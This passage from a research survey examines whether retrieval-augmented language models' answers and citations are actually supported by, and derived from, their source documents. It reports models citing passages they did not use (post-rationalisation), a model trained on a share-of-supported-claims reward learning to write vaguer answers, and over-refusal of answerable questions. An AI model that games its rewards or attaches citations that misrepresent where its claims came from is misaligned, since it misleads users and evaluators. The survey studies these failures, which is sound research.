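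The entailment model's verdicts matched the annotators' on 82.6% of sentences, on average, while annotators matched each other on 88.6%. (The paper's introduction gives the gap as 15% in accuracy, which does not match its own table.) The model's accuracy is only 4.3 points above the 78.3% that would come from giving every sentence in a group the more common label. For WebGPT's answers, approving every sentence would be right 94.9% of the time, and the model was right 91.2% of the time. On a measure that combines the share of unsupported sentences a judge finds with the share of its warnings that are right, the model scored 60.1 and people scored 71.2. This comparison somewhat favors the model, because Chen and colleagues set its cut-off using the same sentences.

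Later judges improved on this. *MiniCheck* (2024) trained a model with 770 million parameters on made-up errors and on claims that combine several sentences. The model matched GPT-4's accuracy in checking claims against documents, at 1/400 of the cost.

### When the passages do not contain the answer

GPT-3.5's support rate was 85% with WebGPT's passages and 73% with the human-collected ones. Chen and colleagues checked 20 questions by hand and found that WebGPT's passages were enough to answer 17 of them, compared with 10 for the human-collected passages and 9 for Bing's. People tend to quote little, perhaps because they already know part of the answer. One question was why baseball players leave the bench when a fight breaks out. WebGPT quoted an explanation from Wikipedia that the fielding team has nine players on the field and the batting team at most five, so leaving the bench evens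 the numbers. The human demonstrator quoted the same article's definition of a bench-clearing brawl but not the explanation. One of Bing's passages was partly off topic, covering bat flipping.

Poor passages explain only about half of the unsupported sentences. Chen and colleagues examined 107 of them and decided that the annotators had been wrong about 15. Of the other 92, 50 came from answers whose passages did not contain what the question asked for, and 42 came from answers with adequate passages. In 36 of those 42, the model had added something that the passages did not mention, and in six it had wrongly combined statements from the passages.

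Wrong combinations were most common in WebGPT's answers, where they made up 7 of the 17 unsupported sentences, counting both good and poor passages. With the same passages, they made up 3 of GPT-3.5's 25 unsupported sentences. A system that keeps close to its documents adds fewer facts of its own, so a larger share of its remaining errors come from misreading the documents. In one example, according to the passages, explosions produce larger P waves (the fastest seismic waves), relative to other waves, than earthquakes do. The answer copied most of its words from the source but attributed the larger P waves to earthquakes.

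Newer studies confirm that better retrieval would solve only part of the problem. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) sorted short-answer questions by whether the retrieved text contained enough information for a definite answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 did well, though not perfectly, when the text was sufficient. When it was insufficient, they often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. But the leading models were right 35% to 62% of the time with insufficient text, so a rule that blocked every such answer would remove many correct ones.

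For long answers, the closest successor is *GaRAGe* (Sorodoc, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), an Amazon benchmark of 2,366 questions. Professional annotators marked which of some 35,000 retrieved passages were relevant, and the researchers measured the share of answers in which every factual sentence had support. For Gemini 1.5, this share was 81.1% when any passage could provide the support and 67.8% when only relevant ones could. For GPT-4o, it fell from 62.9% to 56.2%. These models often based part of an answer on passages that did not properly address the question.

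Those are percentages of whole answers, and a single unsupported sentence fails an answer, so they are not comparable with SALAD's. If each of GPT-3.5's sentences had an independent 85% chance of being supported, only about 34% of its answers would pass. The newer models may therefore be more faithful than GPT-3.5 despite their lower scores.

### Random passages

When GPT-3.5 read random passages, each set of relevant passages supported its answers to almost the same degree as its closed-book answers. The wording was also closest to that of the closed-book answers. This is probably because a passage on earthquakes contains nothing to use in an answer about baseball, so the model relies on its memory. The answers shortened from 219 words to 183, but they shortened about as much with relevant passages. Either the extra text or the prompt's instruction to use information from the documents could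 have caused this.

Random passages had also made little difference in the 2021 experiment, but there the relevant passages had made little difference too. Chen and colleagues offer two reasons why their models behaved differently: Krishna and colleagues had fine-tuned their generator on retrieved text that rarely helped with the answer, and the training questions overlapped heavily with the test questions. WebGPT's results favour the first reason. It was also trained mostly on ELI5 questions, but its training answers came with supporting quotations, and it followed its documents more closely than any other model in the study.

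GPT-4 instead often declined to answer when given random passages, so its average answer shrank from 480 words to 37. Declining seems sensible here, but wholly unrelated passages are the easiest to recognise. In GaRAGe, 427 questions came with passages that a search engine had retrieved as relevant but that were not enough for an answer, and no model declined to answer more than 31% of these questions.

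*RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) made the flaws harder to see by editing good passages so that they contradicted each other, left out a key fact or became ambiguous. With several passages, DeepSeek-R1 did best of more than 30 models, refusing for the right reason in 47.4% of the cases where it should have refused. Claude 4 Sonnet did so in 73.0% of cases with one passage but only 36.1% with several. These figures understate how often the models refused, because refusals for the wrong reason didn't count. GPT-4o missed few of the flaws in single passages, but it also refused over 60% of the questions it could have answered. Results were no better with larger models or longer reasoning.

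Irrelevant text can also make models less accurate. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) put unrelated sentences before short factual prompts and examined the internal workings of five small open models. Adding "Computers are useful" before "The capital of Germany is" lowered the model's raw score for "Berlin" by 1.1, while adding a sentence that gave the answer raised it by 4.8. They traced part of the harm to about ten attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words to the current one. These heads copied material from the unrelated sentence and contributed less to the right answer. Blocking their access to the added text recovered 57% of the lost accuracy across four tasks and largely preserved the benefit of helpful text.

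These models had no instruction training, unlike GPT-3.5 and Alpaca, and the test did not involve long answers. *MUDDLE* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which the harm from irrelevant documents depended on how they related to the question, and some off-topic ones even helped. The 2023 finding holds for random passages and average support rates, but it does not extend to the passages a real retriever returns that are related to the question but don't answer it.

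### The order of the documents

Information from earlier in the passages tended to appear earlier in the answer. This may only reflect the natural order of the material, since a definition usually comes before the details in both. Chen and colleagues therefore shuffled the passages and used the entailment model to find the supporting sentences. The correlation between a sentence's place in the answer and its support's place in the documents was 0.144 in the original order and 0.136 after shuffling. So the models did follow the order of the documents, but only weakly. The entailment model is poorly suited to this test, however, since for Alpaca it gave a correlation of 0.07 where human annotation had given 0.32.

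The answers also drew less on the second half of the documents, apart from the very end. Newer studies suggest that such preferences depend on the model and the prompt:

- *BERAG* (2026) tested questions about images with 20 documents. Qwen2-VL did poorly when the right document was between fifth and twelfth. Its successor, Qwen3-VL, did better overall but still strongly favoured the first four.
- *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (2025) found the weakness in the middle mainly in shorter inputs. In longer ones, accuracy fell when the relevant page came early.
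- *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) measured how much each document influenced the answer. The first documents had more influence when the prompt presented them as ranked, but influence was even once they were shuffled.

None of the three measured support in long answers, so they show where models look for a fact rather than where they invent one.

### The last sentence

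The last sentence of an answer was almost twice as likely to be unsupported as the others. Chen and colleagues found an even stronger pattern in annotated answers from commercial search engines. Most unsupported sentences still come earlier in the answer, because each answer has only one last sentence. If answers have seven sentences and 15% of all sentences lack support, deleting the last sentence of each answer would lower the rate only to about 13%.

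Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, found the same decline in summaries of long documents and tested two explanations. They split each summary into fifths and scored how well the source supported each part, from 0 to 1. Averaged over eight source lengths, Llama 3.1 8B's score fell from 0.75 in the first fifth to 0.62 in the last. Scores for human summaries of a set of news articles dipped in the middle and then recovered, which is evidence against one explanation, that endings are inherently harder to support.

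The other explanation is that a model's attention shifts from the source to its own text as it writes. Llama's attention did shift this way towards the end. Mistral 7B's stayed about the same, and its support score did not fall (0.80 in the first fifth and 0.82 in the last). These results fit the explanation, but they are a correlation across a handful of models.

SALAD's answers might also get worse towards the end because the models run out of evidence. They had only about 400 words of passages and tended to work through them in order, so there may have been little left to report by the last sentence. Zhao and colleagues give a similar explanation for the decline in long closed-book biographies, that the model ran out of facts it knew well. One of Yang and colleagues' remedies fits both explanations. When they had Llama summarise a long source in pieces and then merge the results, the score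 for the last fifth rose from 0.64 to 0.75. With each piece, the model had new evidence and less of its own writing to attend to.

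## Whether the cited source shaped the answer

ALCE checks whether a cited passage supports a sentence, but a passage can support a sentence that the model would have written without it. A model asked for the capital of Germany can answer "Berlin" from memory and then cite a document that supports the answer. The result looks the same as an answer taken from the document.

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation *correct* if the cited document supports the statement, and *faithful* only if the document also had a causal effect on the statement. (A faithful answer, as defined earlier, needs only support from its evidence documents, wherever its claims came from.) They call it *post-rationalisation* when a model answers from memory and then attaches a source that seems to fit. If the statement is that Berlin is the capital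 of Germany, the model might correctly cite a page that says so, or wrongly cite a page on Berlin's nightlife that only contains the word "Berlin".

A researcher can test whether a cited document shaped the answer by changing the documents and running the model again. Wallat and colleagues derive two such tests from their definition. If the researcher alters the relevant fact in the cited document, the model should change its statement or draw on something else. If the researcher adds irrelevant text and the answer stays the same, the citation should also stay the same.

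### Planting words in another passage

Wallat and colleagues ran the second test on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that the company Cohere trained to answer from documents with citations. The model answered questions from Natural Questions using five Wikipedia passages. The researchers took a phrase that the model had cited, usually two to four word pieces long, such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of a different passage. Then they asked the question again. In the 63% to 70% of cases where the phrase reappeared in the answer, they checked whether the model now cited the altered passage.

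| Passage that received the phrase | Model cited it |
|---|---|
| A random passage | 12% |
| One the model had predicted to be relevant but had not cited | 57% |
| One the model had cited for something else | 55% |

The paper's abstract describes this as up to 57% of citations being unfaithful, but that figure is not an estimate for ordinary use because every test case contained planted text. The test also covered only one model and one dataset, and had no control to show how often the model would have cited those passages anyway.

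Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, added the control and repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When they asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, the model named Heath Ledger and cited a passage about him. They then copied four words of its answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the end of a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the passage about Ledger was still there.

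Planting words in a retrieved passage that the model had not cited moved the citation for 14.0% of claims on Natural Questions, and for 14.8%, 9.1% and 2.9% on three other datasets. Without the planted words the rate was zero, because the input was identical to the original.

For passages that the model already cited for another sentence, the rates were 11% to 20% when Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations attached to the claim in question. Counting any citation of the altered passage gave rates of 79% to 90%, but the planted words don't explain these higher rates. In the control, which left out the planted words, the rate was 100% because Khan and Bhuyan had chosen passages that the model cited.

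A moved citation shows that the model matched words when it chose what to cite. It does not show that the answer came from memory, because the model could have taken Ledger's name from the original passage both times. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that the model may instead have been following the instruction to answer from the passages, since the altered passage now contains the words of the claim. They did not check by hand how often this applied.

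### Changing a fact in every passage

Changing a fact in the sources tests more directly where an answer came from. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) had a model answer a question from five passages and looked for a number that appeared in both the answer and the passages. They replaced that number with a false one in every passage and asked the question again. If the model gave the false number, it had used the passages, and if it repeated the original, it had used memory.

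For example, they changed the year of the first iPhone in the passages from 2007 to 1967. Qwen2.5-7B then wrote that Apple released the phone on "June 29, 1967", with two citations. The answer is wrong, but it came from the passages. When they changed the founding date of the Seljuk Empire from 1037 to 1866, the same model still answered 1037 from memory and falsely cited two passages.

These are the results on ALCE's ASQA questions, leaving out answers that gave neither number:

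| Model | Claims classified | Came from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 498 | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 417 | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 456 | 8.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 426 | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 420 | 13.3% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 446 | 15.7% |

The four largest models cited a source for 89% to 100% of the claims they made from memory, about the same share as for claims they took from the passages, so a citation did not show that the model had used a source.

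The measured rate of reliance on memory depends on how implausible the false number is. For the 7-billion-parameter model, it fell to 4.6% when Abbas and colleagues moved dates by two to five years and rose to 16.3% when they moved them by 120 to 200 years. Some of the answers counted as reliance on memory are therefore sensible rejections of an impossible date. An early version of the test also changed the text of passages but not their titles, so a model could read the true year in a title. Correcting this lowered the same model's rate from 18.7% to 8.2%.

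The test is less informative about long explanations because they contain fewer numbers. On ELI5, only 132 of 800 answers had a number that Abbas and colleagues could change, and 4 of the 89 classifiable claims came from memory. The researchers do not know whether these results hold for claims without numbers.

The 7-billion-parameter model relied on memory more often when it could produce the original number without any documents. It answered from memory for 13.2% of the 220 numbers it could produce this way, compared with 2.9% of the 205 it could not. Even for the 220, it usually followed the altered passages.

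### Why checking support does not reveal the origin

If a document and the model's memory both support a claim, even a perfectly accurate judge that compares the claim with the document will approve it, whichever one the model used.

Abbas and colleagues also ran an experiment, testing whether an entailment model could distinguish claims made from memory from claims based on the passages. They measured this with AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random bad case above a random good one. The entailment model scored 0.45 to 0.55, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. They attribute this to models citing passages that agree with what they have written, but the altered passages did not agree. For the 7-billion-parameter model, none of the passages cited for a remembered number contained that number, so an accurate entailment model should have rejected every one. The result mainly shows that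 these entailment models are bad at detecting a wrong date.

Their best detector compares the probability the model assigns to the number with and without the documents. Its average AUC was 0.79, but at most 45% of its warnings were correct on any model. It can detect that a model had already learned a fact, but not whether the model used that knowledge in its answer.

### Finding the right papers without using them

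Larger models also seem to ignore documents that they identify as relevant. *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (Michaels and Johnson, 2026) describes an entry in a competition where systems answered scientific questions from ten supplied papers, some of them irrelevant. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 received the papers' full text, while two pipelines built on Gemma-4-31B, a smaller Google model, received selected extracts. One pipeline also filtered the extracts before writing and removed unsupported citations afterwards. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged what share of the claims in each answer the papers supported.

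| System | Cited papers that were relevant | Claims supported by any of the ten papers | Claims supported by the cited papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 90.4% | 55.9% | 41.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 55.3% | 52.8% |
| Gemma, extracts | 76.6% | 74.1% | 74.1% |
| Gemma, extracts filtered and citations checked | 69.2% | 78.4% | 75.8% |

The two leading models picked the right papers almost every time, yet nearly half of their claims had no support in any of the ten papers. Michaels and Johnson conclude that the models wrote mostly from memory. This is plausible, and they report that a manual audit of GPT-5.5's answers was consistent with it, but the scores measure whether the papers support a claim, not whether the model relied on them. An unsupported claim could also be a misreading, or an inference that the judge did not accept. Altering a finding in the papers and checking whether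 the answers changed would have separated these explanations.

The evidence is also limited, because there were only 47 questions and nobody compared the single judge's verdicts with human verdicts. The Gemma pipelines differ from the other two systems in both the model and the text the model received, so the comparison does not show that stronger models generally rely less on documents.

### Copied words and remembered facts inside the model

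Other researchers have looked inside the model for signs that it relied on the documents. In each layer of a transformer, attention heads bring in information from earlier words, including those in the documents, and a feed-forward network then adjusts the result. These feed-forward networks store much of what the model learned in training.

Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, give each part a score. For an attention head, they take the 10% of document words that it attends to most, average their vectors and measure how similar the average is to the vector of the word being written. A high score suggests that the word draws on the documents. For a feed-forward network, they compare the model's probabilities for the next word before and after the network acts:

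memory score = JSD(probabilities before, probabilities after)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. If a network raises the probability of "brains" from 40% to 80% and lowers that of "nerve" from 60% to 20%, the JSD is about 0.09. The reverse change would give the same score, so JSD measures how much the network changed the prediction but not whether the prediction got worse.

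In Llama-2-7B, 1,006 of 1,024 attention heads had higher document scores in sound answers than in answers with unsupported claims. The heads most closely tied to this difference tended to be ones that copy words. In the later layers, memory scores were higher in the answers with unsupported claims. Sun and colleagues disturbed the copying heads and amplified the networks in those layers. Both changes affected the probability of sound answers more than the same changes elsewhere in the model, which suggests that these parts help to cause the errors. In most cases, the heads had attended to the right text but the model lost the information afterwards.

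ReDeEP detects unsupported claims by subtracting the weighted document scores from the weighted memory scores. The table gives the AUC of its better version for each model, with the best competing method in brackets.

| Model | RAGTruth | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.746 (0.729) | 0.795 (0.711) |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.824 (0.809) | 0.842 (0.721) |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.752 (0.709) | 0.735 (0.704) |

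On RAGTruth the gains are small, and that collection's incomplete annotations make small differences hard to trust.

*FACTUM* (Dassen, Kotula and colleagues, 2026) examined the internal states of two Llama models as they wrote each citation number in long reports based on up to 15 documents. Using a larger model as the judge, the study classed 31% of the 3-billion-parameter model's citations and 19% of the 8-billion-parameter model's as unsupported. The feed-forward networks, which are often linked to stored knowledge, were more active for correct citations. This complicates the idea that unsupported citations come from relying on memory. Dassen and colleagues suggest that the model was confirming the document against what it remembered. Their detector for unsupported citations improved AUC by up to 37.5% over earlier methods.

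The two findings are compatible because Sun and colleagues scored whole answers, while Dassen and colleagues scored only the citation number and measured activity differently. But together they show that greater use of memory does not always mean less support.

Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph*, trace each fragment of an answer back to the text that produced it. Their method starts from a generated word and works backwards through the model's layers, dividing the word's score among all the earlier words while keeping the total unchanged. To measure the link between two fragments, it averages each earlier word's contributions to the content words of the later fragment, then takes the highest average. If "sense" in a source fragment contributes 0.6 to "detect" and 0.4 to "touch" in an answer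 fragment, its average is 0.5, and the link is 0.5 unless another word in the source fragment has a higher average.

Supported fragments mostly traced back to the documents, while unsupported ones drew more on what the model had already written. Near the end of Llama's long summaries, Yang and colleagues saw a similar shift of attention. Hu and colleagues then had a small language model compare each fragment with the text it came from. This method detected unsupported answers better overall than competing methods on RAGTruth and Dolly.

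### How a model decides to cite

A model may produce its citation through a different process than its answer. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B short questions, such as the capital of Uganda, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one. They copied internal states from one run into the other and measured whether the model became more likely to start a citation or end the sentence.

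The model's decision to cite the document depended heavily on whether the same name appeared in the document and the question. Replacing the model's internal state at "Uganda" in the question could restore or remove the citation, even though the question's wording was the same in both runs. The state at the answer word mattered less than the researchers had expected it would if the citation reflected how the model found its answer. Strengthening the components involved in the decision by 20% recovered over 90% of missing citations and hardly affected whether the answers were right.

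This fits the planting tests, in which a few matching words were enough to get a source cited. It does not prove that citing and answering are separate, because van Dort and Heuss did not trace how the model produces the answer. They studied one model, mainly on questions with one-phrase answers.

### When the origin of a claim matters

A reader who opens the cited page and finds the claim there has good reason to believe it, however the model produced it. For a settled fact, such as the capital of Germany, an answer from memory with a correct citation is as useful as one taken from the page. On this view, citation recall and precision measure what the reader needs.

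Whether an answer came from the documents or from the model's memory matters more when the documents contain something new. A model that usually answers from memory can earn high support scores as long as its memory and the documents agree, then fail when a law or a drug dose has changed since its training. Moving a date in the documents by two to five years resembles such a change. In that test, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 kept the old date for 4.6% of claims, and the 14-billion-parameter version did so for 8.5%. A reader who checked the source would catch these errors, but many people don't check when they see a citation.

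On a disputed question, checking the citations may not show whether the sources shaped the answer. Suppose a retriever returns three studies that favour a treatment and two that do not. A model that would have supported the treatment without reading any of them could cite only the first three, and every citation would be correct. To find out whether the studies influenced the answer, someone would have to reverse their results and see whether the answer changed.

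Complete reliance on documents is not ideal either, as the 1967 iPhone example shows. In about a quarter of cases, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 more usefully gave both the altered number and the one it had learned in training, with a warning that the source might be wrong. The 7-billion-parameter version gave this kind of answer once.

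## Later designs: selecting evidence first, checking afterwards, and training for support

A model can have the right documents and still write from memory. To tie answers more closely to the evidence, researchers have tried having the model select the exact text it will use before it writes, searching for evidence and correcting the draft after it writes, and training the model to prefer supported answers.

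### Selecting evidence before writing

RBG, the 2022 system that scored sentences as evidence, made words from good evidence more likely but left the generator free to use others. Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute First, then Generate*, used quotations instead of scores. Their method has three steps:

1. The model copies out the pieces of text that bear on the question. A program looks for each piece in the documents and discards any it cannot find.
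2. The model sorts the pieces into groups, one for each sentence of the answer, and puts the groups in order.
3. The model writes one sentence from each group, taking into account the sentences it has already written. The group becomes that sentence's citation.

They compared this with ALCE's approach, in which the same model (an early version of Google's Gemini) answers and cites in a single pass, using the same documents. On long-form questions, human raters found that citations fully supported 94.4% of sentences, against 87.6% for the single pass. The raters checked an answer in 35 seconds instead of 59, because the cited text for a sentence averaged about 48 tokens instead of 2,153. They rated the answers slightly less helpful (4.5 against 4.7 out of 5).

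These figures may underestimate the gain in support. In the automatic evaluation, 26.9% of the single-pass sentences had no citation. If the raters had counted these as unsupported, the single pass could hardly have scored above 73%, so they probably judged only the sentences with citations.

On summaries of several news articles, a smaller share of sentences was supported when the model selected evidence first (79.9%) than when it did not (89.3%). The model still sees the text around the selected pieces when it writes, and Slobodkin and colleagues found that the unsupported details often came from the same sentence as a selected piece or the next one. These details count as unsupported because the citation covers only the selected piece, which may be half a sentence, whereas a citation to the whole article would cover them. The long-form answers rarely had more than three sentences, so there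 may have been fewer chances for this kind of error.

In *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models*, Huang, Feng and colleagues (2024) trained a model to select its own evidence. Their system, FRONT, writes out quotations with document numbers before it answers. They fine-tuned LLaMA-2 7B on about 8,000 answers from ChatGPT, which also picked out the supporting quotations. They then gave the model pairs of answers with the same quotations, one from ChatGPT and one from a weaker model that kept to the quotations less closely, and trained it to prefer ChatGPT's.

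These are the results on ELI5. The citation score is the harmonic mean of citation recall and precision, and coverage is the share of points from the human replies that the answer includes.

| Version of LLaMA-2 7B | Citation score | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted with examples | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Fine-tuned on answers with citations | 41.2 | 9.6 |
| Fine-tuned to quote first | 46.2 | 10.0 |
| Also trained to keep to its quotations | 56.9 | 9.2 |

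All four versions used the same five passages, so none of the improvement comes from having documents. Ordinary fine-tuning added 37 points, though part of that gain probably came from learning to cite at all. Quoting first added another 5, and training the model to keep to its quotations added almost 11 more. ChatGPT, prompted with the same number of passages, had a lower citation score (48.2) than the final version but better coverage (12.5).

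FRONT can also invent quotations. Annotators judged that about 8% of its quotations on ELI5 did not come from the document FRONT named. Slobodkin and colleagues searched the documents for each piece of text, which would have removed these quotations. WebGPT's browser blocked invented quotations in a similar way.

A newer system, described in *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (Jia, Chang and colleagues, 2026), selects whole passages. One copy of a model rewrites the question, a second selects passages and a third writes the answer. In one example, the question was when the manager who recruited David Beckham ran Manchester United, and the selector kept two of ten passages. Training the selector together with the other two copies, rather than leaving it unchanged after its first fine-tuning, raised average accuracy across three datasets only from 48.1% to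 49.4%. Selecting whole passages also doesn't prevent the third copy from adding facts that aren't in them, so the system relies on a reward during training to discourage this.

### Checking and editing a draft

*RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022) revises a finished draft rather than changing how it is written. PaLM, a Google language model, writes questions covering everything in the draft that needs checking. The system sends each question to Google Search and keeps the most relevant extract of about four sentences. PaLM then checks whether the draft and the extract give the same answer to the question. If the answers differ, it edits the draft to match the extract, changing as little as possible.

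One example in PaLM's instructions includes a draft stating that a sleeping person's nose switches between nostrils every 45 minutes. The question is how often the switch happens, and an article gives the interval as about two hours. Only the number changes in the revised paragraph.

Searching with a question works better than searching with a sentence from the draft, because searching with the sentence tends to find pages that repeat any mistake in it. For example, one draft stated that California produces the most peaches. A search for that sentence found an article making the same claim, while a search for "Which state produces the most peaches?" found a newer article reporting that South Carolina had overtaken California.

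An editor could make any draft fully supported by replacing it with a retrieved page. Gao, Dai and colleagues therefore also measured how much of the draft survived:

preservation = 1 − (characters changed / length of the draft), with a minimum of 0

Changing 20 characters in a draft of 200 gives a score of 0.9, but the score is 0 if human raters decide that the edit changed the draft's intended meaning. The table shows the results, as percentages, for PaLM's paragraph-length answers to 150 questions from Natural Questions. EFEC is an earlier editor trained on single Wikipedia sentences, and LaMDA is a Google dialogue model that revises its own replies.

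| Editor | Sentences supported before editing | After editing | Preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EFEC | 35.4 | 48.3 | 10.4 |
| LaMDA | 18.3 | 30.4 | 21.1 |
| RARR | 35.4 | 43.4 | 83.1 |

RARR kept most of the text but left more than half of the sentences unsupported. EFEC's answers were better supported, largely because it cut them down to one sentence. When the researchers edited 30 answers by hand, they made them fully supported and still preserved 88% of the text, so much better results were possible.

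One reason for the shortfall is that RARR edits a claim only when it finds evidence against it. If the search finds nothing relevant, the claim stays. That is reasonable for a sentence such as "Video games require electricity", which few web pages state, but it also leaves in invented details that nobody has written about.

RARR also made new errors. A draft correctly stated that the television series *In the Heat of the Night* aired on NBC. The search found a page from MeTV, a channel that shows repeats, and RARR changed the network to MeTV. In another draft, RARR corrected the number of fingers on Homer Simpson's hand from five to four, but left the conclusion that he could count to five on one hand.

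### Reading first or finding sources afterwards

*Attributed Question Answering* (Bohnet, Tran and colleagues, 2022) directly compared finding sources before answering with finding them afterwards, though only for short answers. Each system answered questions from Natural Questions and gave one Wikipedia paragraph as its source. For 1,000 questions, five raters judged whether the paragraph fully supported the answer.

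| System | Matches the reference answer | Supported by its source |
|---|---|---|
| Reads one passage, then answers | 41.1% | 65.5% |
| Reads 50 passages, then answers | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Answers from memory, then finds a source | 49.5% | 55.6% |

The system that read 50 passages (second row) had better support and accuracy than the one that answered from memory. The first and third rows are the best systems of each type by support. Between those two, reading first gains ten points of support but loses eight points of accuracy, because the system read only one passage.

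The systems that read first used a model with 3 billion parameters, fine-tuned on the full set of training questions. The system that answered from memory used PaLM, which has 540 billion parameters, and was given only 64 example questions in each prompt. The reading systems did better with a far smaller model, but they were also trained on many more examples of the task.

Support also depended on which passage a system cited. When the system that read 50 passages always cited the top-ranked one, support fell from 63.3% to 51.0%, although its answers stayed the same. Part of the ten-point difference may therefore come from how well each system chose its source rather than from what it answered.

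ALCE has the closest comparison for paragraphs. Reading first also gave ChatGPT much better citation scores there, but its answers covered less of the human replies. A short answer needs a source for only one fact, while a paragraph written from memory needs sources for many, and any of these may be missing from the collection the system searches.

### Training a model to state only the given claims

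Training a model to cite well can reduce how much of the expected content its answers cover. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards*, had LLaMA-2 7B write several versions of each sentence and trained it on the ones with the highest rewards. On ELI5, rewarding only citations gave a citation recall of 62.9% and covered 11.2% of the expected points, while rewarding only coverage gave 41.1% and 13.6%. The entailment model that gave the citation rewards also scored the results, which probably exaggerates the gain in recall. When the researchers inspected 30 answers from their best model, 12 of the 19 citation errors were misreadings of the cited passages.

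*Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (He, Yen and colleagues, 2025) gave models a simpler task. The model receives an instruction and a list of claims, and its answer may contain only claims from that list. In the *full* version it must include every claim, while in the *partial* version it can leave out irrelevant ones. Scoring works claim by claim, as in FActScore, but against the list. Precision is the share of the answer's claims that are on the list, and recall is the share of the list's claims that are in the answer.

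The full version uses F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and the partial version uses precision alone. Retrieval cannot fail in this test because the prompt contains everything the model needs.

Models still added or omitted claims. GPT-4o, the best of the existing models tested, had an average F1 of 90.5% on the full tasks, but only 27.9% of its answers were perfect. Llama 3.1 8B had an average F1 of 69.1%, and 3.7% of its answers were perfect.

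The researchers then trained the Llama model in two stages. They first fine-tuned it on answers that matched their lists closely. Next, they took an answer, randomly removed some claims from its list, and had the model write a second answer from the shorter list. Each answer is right for its own list and wrong for the other. The first, for example, contains claims that are missing from the shorter list. Training on these pairs teaches the model to check the list, because it cannot identify the better answer by style or general plausibility.

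The resulting model, PIC-LM, reached an F1 of 91.0%, and 28.0% of its answers were perfect. On the partial tasks, precision rose from 73.6% to 93.3%, but only 52.9% of answers were perfect, compared with 67.7% for GPT-4o.

A model could score perfectly by pasting in the whole list, so He and colleagues had another model rate how well the answers followed the instructions, on a scale of 1 to 5. Pasted lists averaged 2.01, the original Llama 3.75 and PIC-LM 3.92. PIC-LM did slightly worse than the original on short summaries, where it struggled to keep to a limit of 20 to 25 words.

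The greater risk is that PIC-LM repeats false claims more readily. In one task, models are given a biography with the wrong person's name, such as one that credits Oscar Wilde with discovering quantum mechanics, and score higher by repeating its claims. The original model scored 23.7% and PIC-LM scored 81.0%. Claude 3.5 scored 1.0% because it kept refusing to write the falsehoods. Claude failed this test, but someone who had unknowingly retrieved a bad page would be better off with its refusal.

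He and colleagues also used PIC-LM at the end of a pipeline that checks a draft without searching. Llama 3.3 70B wrote a draft, answered its own questions about it several times, and kept the claims on which its answers agreed. Another model then wrote the final answer from those claims. On requests such as naming politicians born in a given city, 65.9% of the claims were correct when the original Llama 8B wrote the final answer, and 86.0% when PIC-LM did. The checking step was the same, so the 20-point difference came from the final writer, which can undo much of the benefit of checking by adding new mistakes.

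### Penalising answers that the evidence contradicts

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, used documents in a different place. Their model never sees them. It answers from memory, and during training a larger model, Qwen3-32B, compares the answer with retrieved web pages. The reward r is 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 if it finds even one. Training maximises the average of

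r − β × (distance from the original model)

where the distance measures how far the model's word probabilities have moved from where they started, and β sets how much this counts. The second term is there to protect the model's other skills.

The model writes several answers to each question, and the training method compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If one of four answers is free of contradictions and gets a reward of 1 while the others get 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The answer without contradictions scores (1 − 0.25) / 0.43 = 1.7 and becomes more likely, while the others each score −0.6 and become less likely. If all four contain a contradiction, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that question.

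The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B. The second column shows the percentage of claims in biographies that retrieved passages did not support, and the third shows the percentage of wrong answers to PopQA, a set of short factual questions that models could decline to answer. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's replies to a reference model's.

| Training | Unsupported claims | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval |
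|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2 | 71.2 | 54.7 |
| Preference for the more accurate of two answers | 66.9 | 65.2 | 53.0 |
| Reward for the share of supported claims | 51.7 | 43.6 | 42.2 |
| All-or-nothing reward | 45.8 | 26.8 | 53.9 |

A model rewarded for the share of its claims that are supported can raise that share by adding safe or irrelevant statements. Chen, Asai and colleagues found that a model trained this way learned to write vaguer answers, which is consistent with its lower AlpacaEval score. The all-or-nothing reward gives no credit for extra true statements, and each one adds a risk that something in the answer will be contradicted.

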